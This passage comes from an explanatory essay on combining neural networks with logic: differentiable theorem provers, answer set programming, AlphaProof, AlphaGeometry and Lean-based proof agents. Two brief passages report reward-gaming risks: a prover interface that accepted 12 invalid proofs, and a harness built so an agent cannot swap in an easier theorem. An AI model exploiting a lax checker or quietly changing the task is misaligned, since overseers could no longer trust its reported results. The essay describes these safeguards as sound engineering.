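In the designs described so far, a person supplies the rules and only the network learns. Two designs from 2017 also made part of the logic trainable by gradient descent.

Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, were trying to fill gaps in databases of facts. Prolog is brittle at this, because a rule about `grandfatherOf` is no help with a question about `grandpaOf`. Their Neural Theorem Provers search backward as Prolog does, but each symbol has a vector of learned numbers, $\theta$. Instead of checking whether two symbols $g$ and $h$ are identical, the prover measures how close their vectors are:

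$$\text{match}(g, h) = \exp\left(-\lVert \theta_g - \theta_h \rVert_2\right)$$

Identical symbols score 1, and the score falls toward 0 as the distance grows. A proof is only as good as its weakest match, so its score is the minimum along the proof. The score of the query is the maximum over all proofs:

$$\text{score}(q) = \max_{\text{proofs of } q} \; \min_{\text{matches in the proof}} \text{match}(g, h)$$

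Suppose the database states that Abe is Homer's father and Homer is Bart's parent, and contains the rule that the father of a person's parent is that person's grandfather. The query is `grandpaOf(abe, bart)`.

1. The prover matches the query with the conclusion of the rule. If the vectors for `grandpaOf` and `grandfatherOf` are 0.1 apart, this match scores 0.90.
2. The two conditions of the rule match the stored facts exactly and score 1 each. The score of this proof is the minimum, 0.90.
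3. The prover also tries to match the query directly with the fact `fatherOf(abe, homer)`. If `grandpaOf` and `fatherOf` match at 0.50 and Bart and Homer at 0.30, that proof scores 0.30.
4. The query gets the higher score, 0.90.

Training raises the scores of known facts and lowers those of randomly chosen statements that are not in the database. In this example, it would move the vectors for `grandpaOf` and `grandfatherOf` closer together, because they are the weakest match in the best proof.

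The same mechanism can find new rules. The developer supplies a skeleton such as `r(X,Y) :- s(X,Z), t(Z,Y)`, in which *r*, *s* and *t* are unknown relations, each with its own vector. If training moves these vectors close to those of `grandfatherOf`, `fatherOf` and `parentOf`, a person can read the skeleton as the rule that X is Y's grandfather if X is the father of Y's parent. Rocktäschel and Riedel's prover outperformed ComplEx, then a state-of-the-art neural model for this task, on three of four benchmark databases.

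But once matching is a matter of degree, almost anything matches anything else a little. The survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives an example in which a prover can use the fact that An is Bob's mother to answer whether Bob is An's child. It does so by treating "child" as similar to "mother" and Bob as similar to An. Every such match adds another possible proof. In *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale*, Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018) reported that considering every possible proof quickly became infeasible even for small databases, and they kept only the most promising ones.

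The 2017 design also gave up some of Prolog's power. To avoid infinite loops, it didn't apply the same rule twice within a proof, so it couldn't use one repeated rule to trace ancestors back any number of generations. Its scores were not probabilities, since ten independent proofs that each scored 0.3 gave a conclusion no higher score than one such proof did.

Differentiable inductive logic programming focuses more directly on learning rules. Ordinary inductive logic programming searches for rules that, together with known facts, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It needs few examples, but one wrong label can make it reject the correct rule. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) replaced this strict search with gradient descent on weights assigned to candidate rules.

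A much simplified case uses the earlier family, in which Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cleo's. The system has to learn what "grandparent" means. It has one positive example (Ann is a grandparent of Cleo), one negative example (Ann is not a grandparent of Bob) and two candidate rules:

```
grandparent(X,Z) :- parent(X,Y), parent(Y,Z).
grandparent(X,Z) :- parent(X,Z).
```

At first, each rule has a weight of 0.5. The system applies both. Only the first rule derives the positive example, which therefore gets a value of 0.5. Only the second derives the negative example, which also gets 0.5. As *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) explains, each example has a label $\lambda$ (1 for positive and 0 for negative), and training minimizes the average negative log-likelihood. If $v$ is the value that the system derives, this is

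$$L = -\,\text{average of}\; \big[ \lambda \ln v + (1 - \lambda) \ln (1 - v) \big]$$

The loss starts at 0.69. If the first rule's weight rises to 0.9 and the second's falls to 0.1, the loss drops to 0.11, so gradient descent moves toward the correct definition. A wrong label among many right ones would add to the loss but wouldn't disqualify the rule. Because the whole calculation is differentiable, developers can connect it to a network that reads images.

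The system can only choose among candidate rules that fit its template, and it needs a weight for each one. Training may also end with the weight spread over several rules, which leaves no clear rule to read. Recent work suggests that this was a serious limitation. In *ANDRE*, Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) replaced the templates with a learned selection of conditions, using the attention mechanism found in language models. Their system coped with moderate label noise, and they report that it extracted rules substantially better and more stably than earlier differentiable methods. This is progress on the method's main attraction, readable rules, nine years after the original system, but the tests still mostly used standard benchmarks and synthetic data.

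### Rules with exceptions

Many everyday rules have defaults. A shop is open on weekdays unless it is a public holiday, so learning that today is a holiday should cancel the conclusion that the shop is open. Answer set programming is a form of logic programming designed for such rules. Its solvers can list all of a program's solutions, which are called answer sets.

Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *NeurASP*, connected networks to such programs. The approach follows DeepProbLog, as *Extending Answer Set Programs with Neural Networks* (2020) acknowledges, and treats the network's outputs as probabilities of basic facts. The answer sets play the role of the four ways to make 3. The rules can also improve the readings of a trained network. If the network reads two 5s in one row of a sudoku, at least one reading must be wrong, and the program can look for the most probable set of digits that obeys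 the rules.

*A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025) found that these systems often beat fully neural baselines in accuracy, but that most of the datasets had simple inputs and the systems relied on hand-written knowledge. Many tasks, such as addition, did not use the extra expressiveness of answer set programming, so a simpler, faster language would have suited them better. Listing every answer set is slow, and with hundreds of thousands of them the training signal can become uninformative.

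A faster version of NeurASP shows that the approach has progressed, though the problems remain small. According to *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026), it got 97% of sums right with two cards and 83% with three. In the three-card task, it identified individual cards correctly 94% of the time. Three independent readings at that rate would all be right 83% of the time, so the loss of accuracy again seems to come from perception. A rival system, Embed2Sym, hadn't finished either task after 24 hours. With four cards, each label had more than 40,000 answer sets on average, and NeurASP still identified over 80% of the cards.

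### How the frameworks compare in practice

Using these ideas requires choosing a software framework, and until recently there was little basis for comparing them. In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026) built the same four tasks in three general-purpose frameworks: DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS. Scallop uses Datalog, a restricted relative of Prolog developed for databases, and can save time by keeping only the most probable proofs. In the digit example, keeping only one proof would preserve 1+2 and drop 0+3. DomiKnowS is a Python framework that treats rules as constraints on the network's outputs and can call an optimization solver to enforce them.

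The four tasks were deliberately small. One was the familiar digit addition. In another, networks learned whether a set of numbers represented a real person and whether that person worked in a given place, using labels only for combined statements. The third involved properties of lists of numbers. In the fourth, networks answered the question "Is there a red shape above a blue circle?" about simple drawings. The table gives the average training time per example in milliseconds.

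| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop | DomiKnowS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition | 5.8 | 6.5 | 37.7 |
| People and workplaces | 20.7 | 1.5 | 14.9 |
| Lists of numbers | 5.5 | 0.9 | 77.5 |
| Shapes in drawings | 755.1 | 13.2 | 81.0 |

Results on digit addition are a poor guide to how a framework will perform on other tasks. DeepProbLog was slightly faster than the other frameworks on digit addition, the task its builders made famous, but took 57 times as long as Scallop on the drawings. It also needed 3.8 gigabytes of memory for the task about people and workplaces, while Scallop needed 0.3. LEFT, a more specialized framework that only handles questions about images, took 6.2 milliseconds on the drawings.

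*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) gives a second comparison, on a variant of digit addition that keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. With 100 training examples, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks both took about 15 seconds to train. Semantic loss took three to four seconds, NeurASP one to two seconds, and an ordinary network about a tenth of a second.

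Sinha and colleagues are at least as critical of how much work the frameworks require from programmers. DeepProbLog users had to write their own code to convert raw data into logical queries. In the task about people and workplaces, DeepProbLog couldn't train on separate labels for the two combined statements because it doesn't support several queries at once. DomiKnowS lets developers attach a label and a loss to any concept, but for the lists of numbers they had to write out every possible query in advance. Sinha and colleagues think the lack of user-friendly libraries discourages developers from using these methods at all.

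The published comparison gives times and memory use but no accuracy figures, so it can't show whether any of the frameworks would justify this effort. DeepProbLog's creators are trying to reduce it. *DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026) presents a common foundation that translates many neurosymbolic languages into optimized circuits inside PyTorch, the standard software for training networks. A developer could then try probabilities or degrees of truth on the same problem without learning a new framework for each.

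## The case for neural networks that write proofs and programs that check them

Loose coupling avoids most of this integration work. A language model that writes proofs for Lean exchanges only text with it, so nobody has to express Lean's rules as probabilities or circuits. Developers can also swap in a better model without changing the checker.

The case for this design starts from the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Mathematicians may need years to find a proof that Lean's kernel can then check mechanically. As long as the kernel is sound, even a language model that is usually wrong can be useful. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of proving a certain theorem on each try. A mathematician who had to read every attempt would find the model useless. But if the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

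$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $k = 100$, this is 87%, and Lean picks out the correct proof. (Real tries aren't independent, since a model that lacks the key idea will tend to fail every time.)

Lean can also help generate training data. In a method called expert iteration, developers can give a model many thousands of unproved statements, train it on the proofs that Lean accepts, and repeat the process with the improved model. This requires only statements to prove, whereas DeepProbLog could learn to read digits without a label for each one but still needed someone to supply the sums.

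The checker has to be sound during training as well as at the end, because training rewards whatever the checker accepts. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) tested a small open-source prover on MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems from mathematical olympiads and undergraduate courses. The interface that ran the prover's tactics one at a time did not originally use Lean's kernel to check the results, and it accepted 12 invalid proofs. They changed the interface so that the kernel checks each new piece of a proof, and they also run every finished proof through Lean.

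### How AlphaProof learns and searches

AlphaProof is the best-known system of this kind. As Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains, it combines a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Lean determines whether a proof is complete, much as the rules of those games determine who has won.

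AlphaZero could play an unlimited number of games to train on, but a prover had far too few formal problems. Google DeepMind therefore fine-tuned a version of Gemini, its general language model, to translate about one million ordinary problems into Lean. This produced about 80 million formal statements, according to Chen and Jiang (2026) in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*. The translations didn't have to be accurate. If the model left out the condition that a number is positive, for example, the problem changed, but it was still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

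Chen and Jiang describe proving a theorem as a game for one player. The position is the list of goals that remain to be proved, together with the assumptions available for each. A move is a tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns either the new goals or an error. Each step costs one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, only the longest branch counts:

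$$G(s) = -1 + \min_i G(s_i)$$

Here $G(s)$ is the score for proving goal $s$, and $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the subgoals that the tactic leaves. If it leaves none, the score is −1. For example, if a tactic splits "P and Q" into two subgoals, and P takes two more steps and Q takes five, the score is −1 − 5 = −6.

A neural network guides the play in two ways. Its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that tactic $a$ is a good move for goal $s$. Its value estimate predicts the score from that goal onward, which measures how much work remains. The network learned first from a large collection of code and mathematical text, then from the individual steps of proofs that people had written in Lean, and after that mainly from its own attempts.

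To see how the search works, suppose the goal is to prove `b = a ∧ a + 0 = b`, where `∧` means "and", from the assumption `h` that `a = b`.

1. The policy suggests two tactics, `exact h` and `constructor`. Lean rejects `exact h`, because `h` is a proof of `a = b` and the goal is a different statement. The search discards it.
2. Lean accepts `constructor`, which splits the goal into `b = a` and `a + 0 = b`. The proof needs both, so the search works first on the subgoal with the worse value estimate. Proving the easy half would be a waste of time if the hard half turned out to be impossible.
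3. The tactic `exact h.symm` proves `b = a`, and `simpa using h` simplifies `a + 0` to `a` and proves the other half.
4. No goals remain. The proof uses three tactics, but its longest branch has two steps, so it scores −2.

In a real problem, every goal has many possible tactics and most of them lead nowhere. The search has to divide its effort between tactics that have gone well so far and tactics that it has hardly tried. AlphaProof uses a rule similar to AlphaZero's, which picks the tactic with the highest value of

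$$Q(s,a) + c \, \pi(a \mid s) \, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the results from tactic $a$ so far, $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has visited the goal, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried the tactic there, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, $c$ is 1, and the search has visited a goal nine times, choosing tactic A each time with an average value of 0.5. The policy gives A a probability of 0.6 and tactic B a probability of 0.3. B is untried, so its $Q$ is 0. A scores 0.5 + 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.68 and B scores 0 + 0.3 × 3/1 = 0.9, so the search tries B next.

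When AlphaProof finds a proof or a disproof, the steps become training data for the network. A scheduling program then chooses more problems, giving priority to those AlphaProof has never solved or solves only sometimes. AlphaProof searches longer on problems it has repeatedly failed to solve.

For the hardest problems, Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof further after the problem was known. A language model writes many variants of the problem, and AlphaProof runs its usual training loop on the variants and the original together. If a problem asks for all pairs of whole numbers (*a*, *b*) with some property, one variant might fix *b* at 1. Solving the variants can teach the network techniques that the original needs. This is called test-time reinforcement learning, because the network keeps training while it works on the problem it has to solve. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, Rute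 (2024) wrote on the Lean community's forum that only one earlier paper, on TacticZero, had used reinforcement learning to prove a single theorem. Rute expected the method to be much more efficient than existing ones once a system could spend hours or days on one problem.

### AlphaProof's Olympiad result and what it cost

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for the world's best school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. One of the three was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which was enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers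 and Joseph Myers marked the solutions.

The contestants had only two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took up to three days for some problems. People also translated the problems into Lean by hand, because a mistranslation that is harmless in training would invalidate a contest solution. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and Lean can't supply the answer. According to Google DeepMind's description, quoted in the thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, generated hundreds of candidate answers, which included the correct one for every problem that needed an answer. This use of Gemini fits the argument for loose coupling, because a wrong guess could waste time but couldn't lead to a valid proof of a false answer.

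Kripner and Straka give Google DeepMind's reported computing figures in TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. Translating the problems took 100,000 TPU-days and the main reinforcement learning took 80,000, which together would occupy a single chip for nearly 500 years. Test-time reinforcement learning took another 500 TPU-days per problem, the equivalent of about 170 chips running for three days.

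To build NanoProof, Kripner and Straka copied AlphaProof's search method and trained the system from scratch with less than one ten-thousandth of the computing power. NanoProof proved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test problems with 16 attempts at each, more than two earlier systems of the same type, but it can't handle problems at the level of the IMO. So the method works on a university budget, but winning a medal in 2024 took the resources of a large company.

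### AlphaGeometry and the division of labour

In AlphaProof, the network proposes each step and Lean only checks it. AlphaGeometry leaves most of the proving to a symbolic deduction engine, which starts with the facts in the problem and applies rules of geometry until it can derive nothing new. If it hasn't reached the goal, a language model suggests an auxiliary construction, such as an extra point or line, and the engine starts again with the larger diagram.

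A standard school theorem shows why constructions matter. In triangle ABC, the sides AB and AC are equal, and the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. An engine whose only useful rule compares two triangles cannot apply it, because the figure has only one. If the network suggests adding M, the midpoint of BC, and joining it to A, the figure contains two triangles, ABM and ACM. AB equals AC, BM equals CM, and both triangles share the side AM. The engine concludes that the triangles are congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal.

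For a problem in the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaGeometry 2's neural network contributed one point, E, which created many pairs of similar triangles. The system finished the proof 19 seconds after receiving the formal version of the problem. Gowers called the ability to find such non-obvious constructions very impressive. A bad suggestion would have added useless facts to the diagram, but it couldn't have made the proof invalid.

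Another advantage of geometry is that a computer can generate the training problems. A program draws random diagrams and the engine works out what is true of them. According to Chen and Jiang, the first AlphaGeometry was trained on over 100 million synthetic problems and solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

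A general language model later did the network's job with much less data. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, built InternGeometry, an agent that can exchange up to 200 messages with a deduction engine on each attempt. The model suggests constructions and intermediate claims, and the engine tries to prove the claims. With 256 attempts at each problem, InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 42 for AlphaGeometry 2. It was trained on 13,000 examples, while AlphaGeometry 2 was trained on 300 million. InternGeometry's performance dropped significantly when the model could suggest only constructions.

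Most of the problems that InternGeometry failed to solve involve calculations that its engine can't express, so a better network wouldn't help. Specialized engines are limited in this way, which is also why AlphaGeometry couldn't help with the two combinatorics problems in 2024. Lean can express all of these subjects, but it leaves the network with much more to do.

### Learning from failed proofs

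In theorem proving, the training signal is usually 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. Most attempts at a hard theorem score 0, which gives the network almost no information about what went wrong. Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem.

A network's mistakes are a bigger problem in long proofs. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps, the network gets each step right 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the proof. Only about one attempt in 194 will succeed, since $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. If the network makes eight attempts, all of them will fail about 96% of the time.

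GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models, shows exactly what is lost. It makes several attempts at the same problem and gives each attempt $i$ an advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for that attempt. Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so there is nothing to push the network in any direction. The same happens if all eight succeed. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, therefore kept a problem for this stage of training only if the network had solved it in one to five of eight attempts.

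One remedy is to break the theorem into subgoals. If the 50-step proof divides into two independent lemmas of 25 steps, each attempt at a lemma succeeds about 7% of the time. The network then needs about 14 attempts per lemma on average, or 28 short attempts in total instead of 194 long ones, because it can keep one proved lemma while it works on the other. The difficulty is finding a good division, because a false or useless lemma misdirects the search.

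Another remedy is a curriculum, in which the problems get harder as the network improves. AlphaProof's scheduling program creates one by favoring problems at the edge of the network's ability, and its variants of a contest problem serve the same purpose. Zhao and colleagues made the idea more precise for geometry, where they could generate problems that needed a chosen number of deduction steps. If the network solves a fraction $p$ of problems at some level of difficulty, a success exceeds the average reward by $1-p$ and a failure falls short of it by $p$. The average size of this gap is

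$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

The gap is largest, at 0.5, when the network solves half the problems, and only about 0.01 when it solves 0.5% of them. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the difficulty to keep the gap as large as possible. Training directly on hard problems went badly, and training only on easier ones left the network unable to handle Olympiad problems.

Leang and colleagues trained a model to write Lean proofs through ordinary supervised learning in easy, medium and hard stages. They also had a language model rewrite known problems in five ways, such as simplifying a statement, generalizing it or proposing a lemma. Their model, with 4 billion weights, proved 86.1% of the MiniF2F test problems within 32 attempts, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model with 671 billion weights, proved 82.4%. But every prover they tested did worse when they rewrote the benchmark's problems in the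 same ways, which suggests that MiniF2F scores partly reflect familiarity with its particular statements.

Lean can also supply a richer signal than pass or fail. When a proof fails, Lean's output shows which tactics ran without error and where the first error occurred. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used this information to give each tactic its own reward:

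$$\varphi = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the whole proof passes} \\ -0.05 & \text{if the proof fails, for tactics before the first error} \\ -0.10 & \text{if the proof fails, from the first error onward} \end{cases}$$

Every tactic after an error gets the larger penalty, because the network wrote it as a continuation of an invalid proof. Kim and Yun subtract the group's average pass-or-fail reward from $\varphi$ and add the result to the ordinary advantage at the first word or symbol of each tactic. That first word or symbol is usually the tactic's name, which determines how the proof will proceed.

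If all eight attempts fail, the ordinary advantage is zero, but valid tactics now get −0.05 and invalid ones −0.10, so the network still learns to prefer tactics that Lean can run. The effect is weaker when some attempts succeed. With two successes in eight, a valid tactic in a failed proof gets −0.88 and an invalid one −0.93, so training discourages both almost equally.

The measured gains were modest too. With 64 attempts per problem, a model with 7 billion weights scored 56.7% on MiniF2F before the training. Pass-or-fail training raised this by 1.2 points, and adding the rewards for individual tactics raised it by 2.5. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, the score hardly changed. One reason may be that Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether it is useful. For example, it would accept both steps if a prover rewrote `a = b` as `b = a` and then back again,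 even though the proof would be no further along.

Kim and Yun's method narrows the gap between loose and tight coupling, because the checker helps locate the mistake. It still doesn't give the network anything comparable to the gradients that DeepProbLog calculates for each digit.

### From tree search to agents that read error messages

In most early neural provers, as in AlphaProof, a network suggested one step at a time and a program searched through the possibilities. *Compile to Compress* (2026) traces the shift from these systems to language models that write a complete proof. At first, developers fine-tuned the models on large collections of Lean proofs. Then they rewarded the models for proofs that Lean accepted, and some began to feed Lean's error messages back to the model so that it could correct its proof.

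A model that writes a whole proof at once has the disadvantage of having to predict what each tactic will do, whereas a step-by-step prover receives the exact list of remaining goals after each tactic. But Kripner and Straka point out that developers can use any strong language model to write whole proofs without adapting it, while tree search needs specially prepared data and close integration with Lean. A whole-proof model also recovers much of the missing information once it can compile its work and read the errors.

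*Goedel-Architect* (2026) includes the instructions for an agent that works this way. The agent writes a plan and compiles a partial proof, with `sorry` in place of any subgoal it can't yet prove. Lean accepts `sorry` as a placeholder, so the agent can test the outline before filling in the details. It then reads the errors and the remaining goals, changes the proof and compiles it again. For example, if the agent tried `exact h` in the background section's proof of `b = a`, the error message would give it enough information to replace `h` with `h.symm`.

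The agent can't finish by proving an easier theorem, because the surrounding software keeps only the body of the submitted proof and puts it under the original statement. It discards any other definitions that the agent added at the top level.

Progress with such systems has been fast. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) reported in July that its system had proved 121 of 155 past IMO problems. On its lightest setting, the system proved 201 of the 657 problems then in PutnamBench, a collection of formalized problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), whose developers trained the model to call tools, solved 87.9% of PutnamBench that December. It also solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours, with computation on each problem limited to the equivalent of 40 days on one Nvidia H20 chip.

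Ju, Gao and colleagues report in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) that two other agents, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12. Tree search is still in use, however. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, combines it with a component that reasons in ordinary language, and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with tree search could compete with large general models given the same computing power.

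By May 2026, solving every problem on the 2025 Putnam no longer required a specially trained prover. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) solved all 12 with general language models and no additional training. It runs three kinds of agent in a loop, one to plan the proof, one to check the plan and one to write the Lean code. If the proof fails, the system revises the plan instead of only patching the code. Competitors had needed much more time to solve the full set, but solutions to the problems had been public for months by May 2026.

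Li and colleagues also tested MerLean-Prover on 23 theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. It proved 10, while the best published open-source system had proved eight. The loop also worked with Anthropic's smaller models. Claude Sonnet proved all four theorems it was given, and Claude Haiku proved the two short ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the software around the model is a central factor in success, alongside the model's ability.

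According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), five systems, including Aleph Prover and Midas Prover, proved all 672 PutnamBench problems in August and September 2026. Models may have seen published solutions to past Putnam problems in training, so this is weaker evidence of originality than a good score on a new contest. It is still strong evidence that models can write formal proofs, since textbook solutions don't come with Lean code. Large general models also now do much better than small specialized ones. In June 2026, the larger of Leang and colleagues' two main models, with 32 billion weights, solved only 93 of the problems.

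Agents have begun to produce new mathematics in the same way. Ju and colleagues used two agents to settle a question in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. The first, Rethlas, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and worked in ordinary language. It searched a database of about 13.6 million mathematical statements and found a result that became a key part of the proof. The second, Archon, translated the argument into Lean and filled in several non-trivial gaps, with essentially no human help.

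AlphaProof used Lean at every step of its search, but Rethlas found the proof without Lean, and Archon used Lean only afterwards to complete the argument. A version of Gemini had already reached gold-medal level at the IMO using only ordinary language. The more reasoning a general model can do without a theorem prover, the more the case for combining the two depends on the value of checking the result.

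## The case that general neural networks will make hybrids unnecessary

Some of the best-known researchers in AI expect general neural models to keep taking over work that once seemed to require explicit rules. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, told Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* that logic-based researchers were wrong to start by trying to reproduce the deliberate reasoning that sets people apart from other animals. He thinks it works much better to start with perception and intuition, which many animals have, and let reasoning come later.

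Hinton also recalls that this case looked weak in the 1980s. Networks could read the amounts on checks but couldn't recognize a bird in a photograph. Their builders could only suggest that a thousand times more data and computing power might help, which critics would have taken as an excuse. According to Hinton, the networks needed about a million times more, and with that they worked very well.

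### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award, sees the same pattern across the history of AI. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off. The built-in knowledge also complicates the system, which makes it harder to take advantage of more computing power.
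4. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so general methods that can use more of it eventually win.

In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In the 1970s, statistical methods for speech recognition had already beaten systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

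The advantage of building a rule into a network may not last, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the rule lets the network learn a task from a tenth of the examples, and so with about a tenth of the computing. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same budget will buy ten times as much computing in less than seven years, enough to train a network without the rule.

Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes AI researcher Jiayuan Mao's hybrid system, which answers questions about how objects in a scene relate to each other. A purely neural system would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Mao's hybrid needs a tenth of that, and reaches 92% with 1% of the examples. Sutton could accept these figures and reply that the advantage is temporary. That reply is good if examples are plentiful and computing power is the main constraint,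 but less convincing for a robot that has to collect its examples by handling real objects, since cheaper chips don't make that any faster.

In his essay, Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, so his argument doesn't rule out symbolic AI in general, though it is often read that way. The chess program that beat Kasparov was symbolic, because it searched through explicit moves that followed explicit rules, and Sutton counts it as a success. AlphaProof fits his argument even better because it combines search with learning. People wrote the rules that Lean enforces, but these rules, like those of chess, don't include a strategy.

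On this reading, the argument counts against expert systems and against hybrids in which programmers supply most of the solution, such as the sorting program in which DeepProbLog's network had only one decision to learn. It doesn't count against networks that write proofs for a checker. The recent history of theorem proving also fits this reading, since general language models have overtaken many specially trained provers, but Lean still checks their proofs.

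In 2025, Sutton drew a broader conclusion, saying that the lesson still applies and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." He seems to object mainly to the manual work, which symbolic methods don't always require. The winning systems also still have some built-in structure. Sutton acknowledges in his essay that modern vision networks have convolution built in, so they look for the same features everywhere in an image. Stockfish, the best chess program today, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves.

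Scientific American also reports that the vast majority of members surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought neural networks alone would not be enough to match human intelligence. Sutton has a reason to discount such polls, because most computer-chess researchers had favored methods built on human knowledge of chess before a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997.

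### Reasoning in ordinary language

About two months before the 2025 IMO, the organizers emailed OpenAI about taking part in a formal version of the contest, with problems and proofs in Lean. OpenAI declined because, according to Noam Brown, one of the researchers involved, it was "focused on general reasoning in natural language without the constraints of Lean" (quoted by Willison in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models both reached gold-medal level on the ordinary version of the problems without using Lean.

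Brown's colleague Alex Wei gave the reason for this preference in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Wei thinks people can reason informally about much more of the world than they can formalize. The team chose proofs in ordinary language partly because they are hard to verify. Lean can check a formal proof automatically, but no program can do the same for several pages of English. A training method that works without such a check might also work for a legal argument or a business plan, which Lean can't check. The team described its method only in general terms, so outsiders can't judge how widely it applies.

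A stronger result came in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart if there are $n$ points in a plane. A square grid gives about $2n$ pairs, and a rescaled grid does slightly better. Erdős conjectured that the number could never exceed $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's construction gives at least

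$$n^{1+\delta}$$

pairs, with a fixed $\delta$ greater than zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. The construction used algebraic number theory, which specialists had not expected to matter for this problem. OpenAI hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics or built software around it to search for proofs. A theorem prover is therefore not necessary for finding original mathematics.

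But someone still had to check the results. Three former IMO medalists graded each of OpenAI's contest proofs, and Brown and Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, said they couldn't follow the proofs themselves. A group of outside mathematicians checked the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. This kind of checking is impossible if the argument is too long to read. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. (It wasn't the work of a neural model alone in another sense, either. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasizes that Alpöge guided the work over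 a period of months.)

When the interviewer asked whether informal methods could now match or surpass formal verification, Brown said that this was the wrong conclusion. Brown thought general AI could work with a formal system as mathematicians work with Lean, and that the combination might be better. OpenAI's choice in 2025 is much stronger evidence about how to train a model to reason than about whether that model should use a proof checker afterwards.

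### What symbols leave out

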